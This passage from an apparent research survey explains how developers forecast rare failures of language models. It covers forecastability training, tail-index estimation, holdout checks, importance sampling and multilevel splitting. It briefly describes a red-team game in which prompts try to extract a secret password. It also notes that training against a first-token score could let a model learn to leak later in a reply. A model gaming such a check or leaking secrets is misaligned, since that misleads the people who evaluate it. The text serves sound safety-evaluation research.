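If common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula cannot help much, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, fit the line to the first, and measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the second. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

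Without a safeguard, this training can make a model's risk more predictable by raising it. In one experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore discards the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

The two main test settings were a password game and a gridworld. In the password game, Qwen3-0.6B was told to keep a password secret and then given prompts designed to extract it. In the gridworld, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Both included a rare, risky kind of input that small evaluation sets usually missed. In the password game, these inputs made up 0.3% of the prompts, so about 86% of 44-prompt evaluation sets would contain none.

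Training cut the squared error about 60-fold for passwords the model had not trained on. Measured in orders of magnitude, the squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.070, so the typical error shrank from a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8. In the gridworld, the squared error fell 14-fold. Training can therefore make a model's worst case much easier to forecast, at least for new inputs of the kinds it trained on.

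It is less clear that the training straightens the tail. Training the gridworld agent only to perform better, with no attempt to improve the forecast, cut the error 15-fold. In the password game, forecastability training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. It can also narrow the range of the top scores, which tends to make errors smaller whatever the shape of the tail. In later runs on a harder version of the game, the main method cut the squared error 185-fold, but when Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to roughly their original spread, the error was about five times larger than before training. They caution that this is only one of several ways to adjust for spread.

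They also developed a gentler version that limits how much the risk changes and how much the tail is squeezed. It cut the squared error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on WildChat, and most of the gain remained after adjusting for spread. The WildChat forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out from training. An earlier attempt on WildChat had ruined the models, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. The safeguard meant to preserve normal behavior failed to detect this because it monitored the wrong position in the output.

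Training against a score can also make that score less informative. The password score covers only the first token of a reply (a token is a word or part of one), so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in longer replies from the original and trained versions of a larger model, with 8,064 replies from each. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, and the trained model leaked it in none. If the replies were independent, this would put the trained model's leak rate on those prompts below about 1 in 2,700 with 95% confidence.

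For a developer interested in one-in-a-billion failures, the main limitation is that the simulated deployments in the two main settings were only 20 times larger than the evaluation sets. The method also needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of training prompts, and nobody can score billions of prompts to train on them. The forecast would still miss any kind of prompt absent from both training and evaluation.

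### What 100 exceedances reveal about the tail

A sample that contains every kind of prompt may still not determine the tail's shape. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate the probability that each answer from four language models to a public set of prompts was toxic. Zhou tested whether γ distinguishes models with similar average and tail-average toxicity, and fixed the rules for accepting such a claim before the main runs.

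In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 5% of scores (100 exceedances). For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimated γ was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00. After Zhou added random noise to the model's inputs, the estimate rose to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, this apparent difference of 0.28 shrank to 0.009. Both pilot fits had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, so passing one does not mean that the estimate of γ is reliable.

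An interval this wide makes distant extrapolation almost meaningless. Under a generalized Pareto tail with scale σ, the level with tail probability p lies above the threshold by

(σ/γ) · (d^γ − 1), where d = 0.05/p for the top 5% of scores

Here are the results at the two ends of the interval, for an unbounded score with the same σ in both cases:

| Tail probability p | Distance above threshold, γ = 0.235 | Distance above threshold, γ = 1.004 | Ratio |
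|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 8.3σ | 100σ | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 50σ | 52,000σ | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 270σ | 53 million σ | 200,000 |

If failures begin 270σ above the threshold, ten billion queries would produce 10 failures with γ at the low end of its interval and about 1.9 million with γ at the high end. In a real fit, a higher γ usually comes with a smaller σ, which would narrow the gap somewhat. Hill's estimator, which assumes a Pareto tail, would also give a narrower interval, from about 0.55 to 0.82 for the same estimate and number of exceedances. The one-in-a-billion levels at the two ends of that interval would still differ by a factor of about 120.

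Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in γ with 80% power takes at least 1,570 exceedances per model, or about 31,400 prompts. This assumes that γ is near zero. The requirement grows in proportion to (1 + γ)², to about 5,700 exceedances at γ = 0.9. In the developer's running example, a difference of 0.1 in γ would change the one-in-a-billion level by a factor of 5.4.

The estimates also depended on the scale of the scores. On the probability scale, the four models had estimates of γ from 0.91 to 1.21, which would indicate very heavy tails, but three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. Zhou then converted each probability q to its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and refitted the top 1%. The new estimates ranged from −0.18 to almost zero, indicating light tails, and all four fits passed.

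Zhou attributes the heavy tails to the classifier's scores piling up at the ceiling of 1. But any logarithm would produce part of the change. For small probabilities, the log-odds nearly equal log q, and the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential, with a generalized Pareto γ of zero. A heavy tail for the probabilities and an exponential tail for the log-odds can therefore both fit the same scores while the probabilities are small, but extending the heavy tail above 1 would be a mistake.

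Zhou's evidence comes from one set of prompts and four models, and no difference in γ has yet passed the rules on real data. The final comparison used only one pair of models, whose estimates differed by 0.095, just under Zhou's preset minimum of 0.10. The study is therefore better evidence about how easily γ can mislead than about whether these models' tails differ.

### Checks within the sample

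The easiest check is to forecast part of the data from the rest. The developer could fit the line to 500 randomly chosen prompts, predict the highest score among the other 4,500, and repeat this with new random splits. The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Even 200 splits would not amount to 200 independent tests, because the highest-scoring of the 5,000 prompts would be in the larger part 90% of the time, so most of the forecasts would be compared with the same score.

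Angell and colleagues ran this kind of check on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. They used the estimated risks for 30% of the prompts to predict how likely the highest risk among the other 70% was to exceed various levels. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

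Splitting the prompts by kind is a harder test. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the mildest kind of prompt in the password game and forecast the others, the typical error for the untrained model rose from a factor of 57 to about 5,200. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. A developer could leave out each known kind of prompt in turn and measure the forecast's error on it, but this check can't cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

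Changing k, the number of top scores used in the fit, tests for curvature. Schwarzer and Niekum did this for two properties of the WildChat answers. For answer length, the average error followed the pattern expected from rank noise alone. For a measure of how improbable the answer's wording was, the average error grew from 1.1γ with 10 fitted scores to 6.6γ with 500, which they attribute to curvature. Analysts should choose a range of thresholds in advance and report all the results. In Zhou's data, one pair of models appeared to differ at only one of five thresholds.

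The developer should also refit the line on another reasonable scale. In the earlier example, the elicitation probability was one in a trillion for the one-in-500 prompt and one in 100 million for the one-in-5,000 prompt. A straight line in the log-odds can pass through the same two points as the line in the elicitation score:

| Share of prompts above the level | Line in the elicitation score | Line in the log-odds |
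|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 215,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,400 | 94% |
| 1 in a billion | 12% | almost 100% |

The lines differ by at most a factor of about 1.6 between the two fitted points, so ten noisy scores could not show which line is right. At one in a million, one line predicts a prompt that rarely causes a failure, and the other predicts a prompt that nearly always does. If two defensible scales give such different forecasts, the developer has little reason to report only one.

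### Direct estimates of rare events

Methods that can estimate a small probability without extrapolation, such as importance sampling, are a useful test of a forecast. Angell and colleagues sampled 500 answers per prompt from a model altered to fail more often, then reweighted them to estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would find a failure in only about 5% of sets of 500 answers.

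They compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, which are too few to check probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some estimates were far smaller, including one of 5 × 10^(−12). The method needs access to the model's weights and an automatic judge that recognises failures reliably. If the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original can produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

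Importance sampling of this kind estimates the risk of one prompt, and that risk can change greatly with the wording. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 1.4 × 10^(−7) to 1.4 × 10^(−3). A developer would therefore need estimates for many prompts, and would still need to know how common the risky ones are.

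Multilevel splitting can help when the inputs themselves are rare. It splits a rare event into more common steps, estimates the probability of passing a low level, then of passing a higher level given the first, and so on, and multiplies the results. Nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the cases that passed and generates new ones near them, so it doesn't need to draw random samples until the rare event occurs by chance.

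*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tests splitting on the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. These probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which was feasible because the models had only one, two or four layers. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest events, and a competing method tended to overestimate their probabilities. Splitting was less biased than the competing method, but its errors varied more between tokens. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the competing method scored better.

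Even these reference values are rough for the rarest events. A one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. The splitting method works on the model's internal states instead of on text. It assumes a distribution for those states, and some states it generates may not correspond to any possible input. The test used random tokens, not natural prompts, and nobody knows whether the results carry over to large models.

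Eshra and colleagues use a form of splitting that needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers, and also tested the open-weight models for endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they used 3,700 evaluations to estimate a probability of 3.4 × 10^(−4) that an answer reaches 20,000 tokens. The same number of ordinary samples would contain about one such answer.

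In four comparisons on less rare events or larger samples, their average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, but they did not validate much smaller probabilities. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the artificial prompts they sent to Claude. Changing the auxiliary model that generates the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. A developer who uses splitting to check a forecast should therefore draw the prompts for both from the same distribution. Otherwise, a disagreement could come from the prompts rather than the fitted line.
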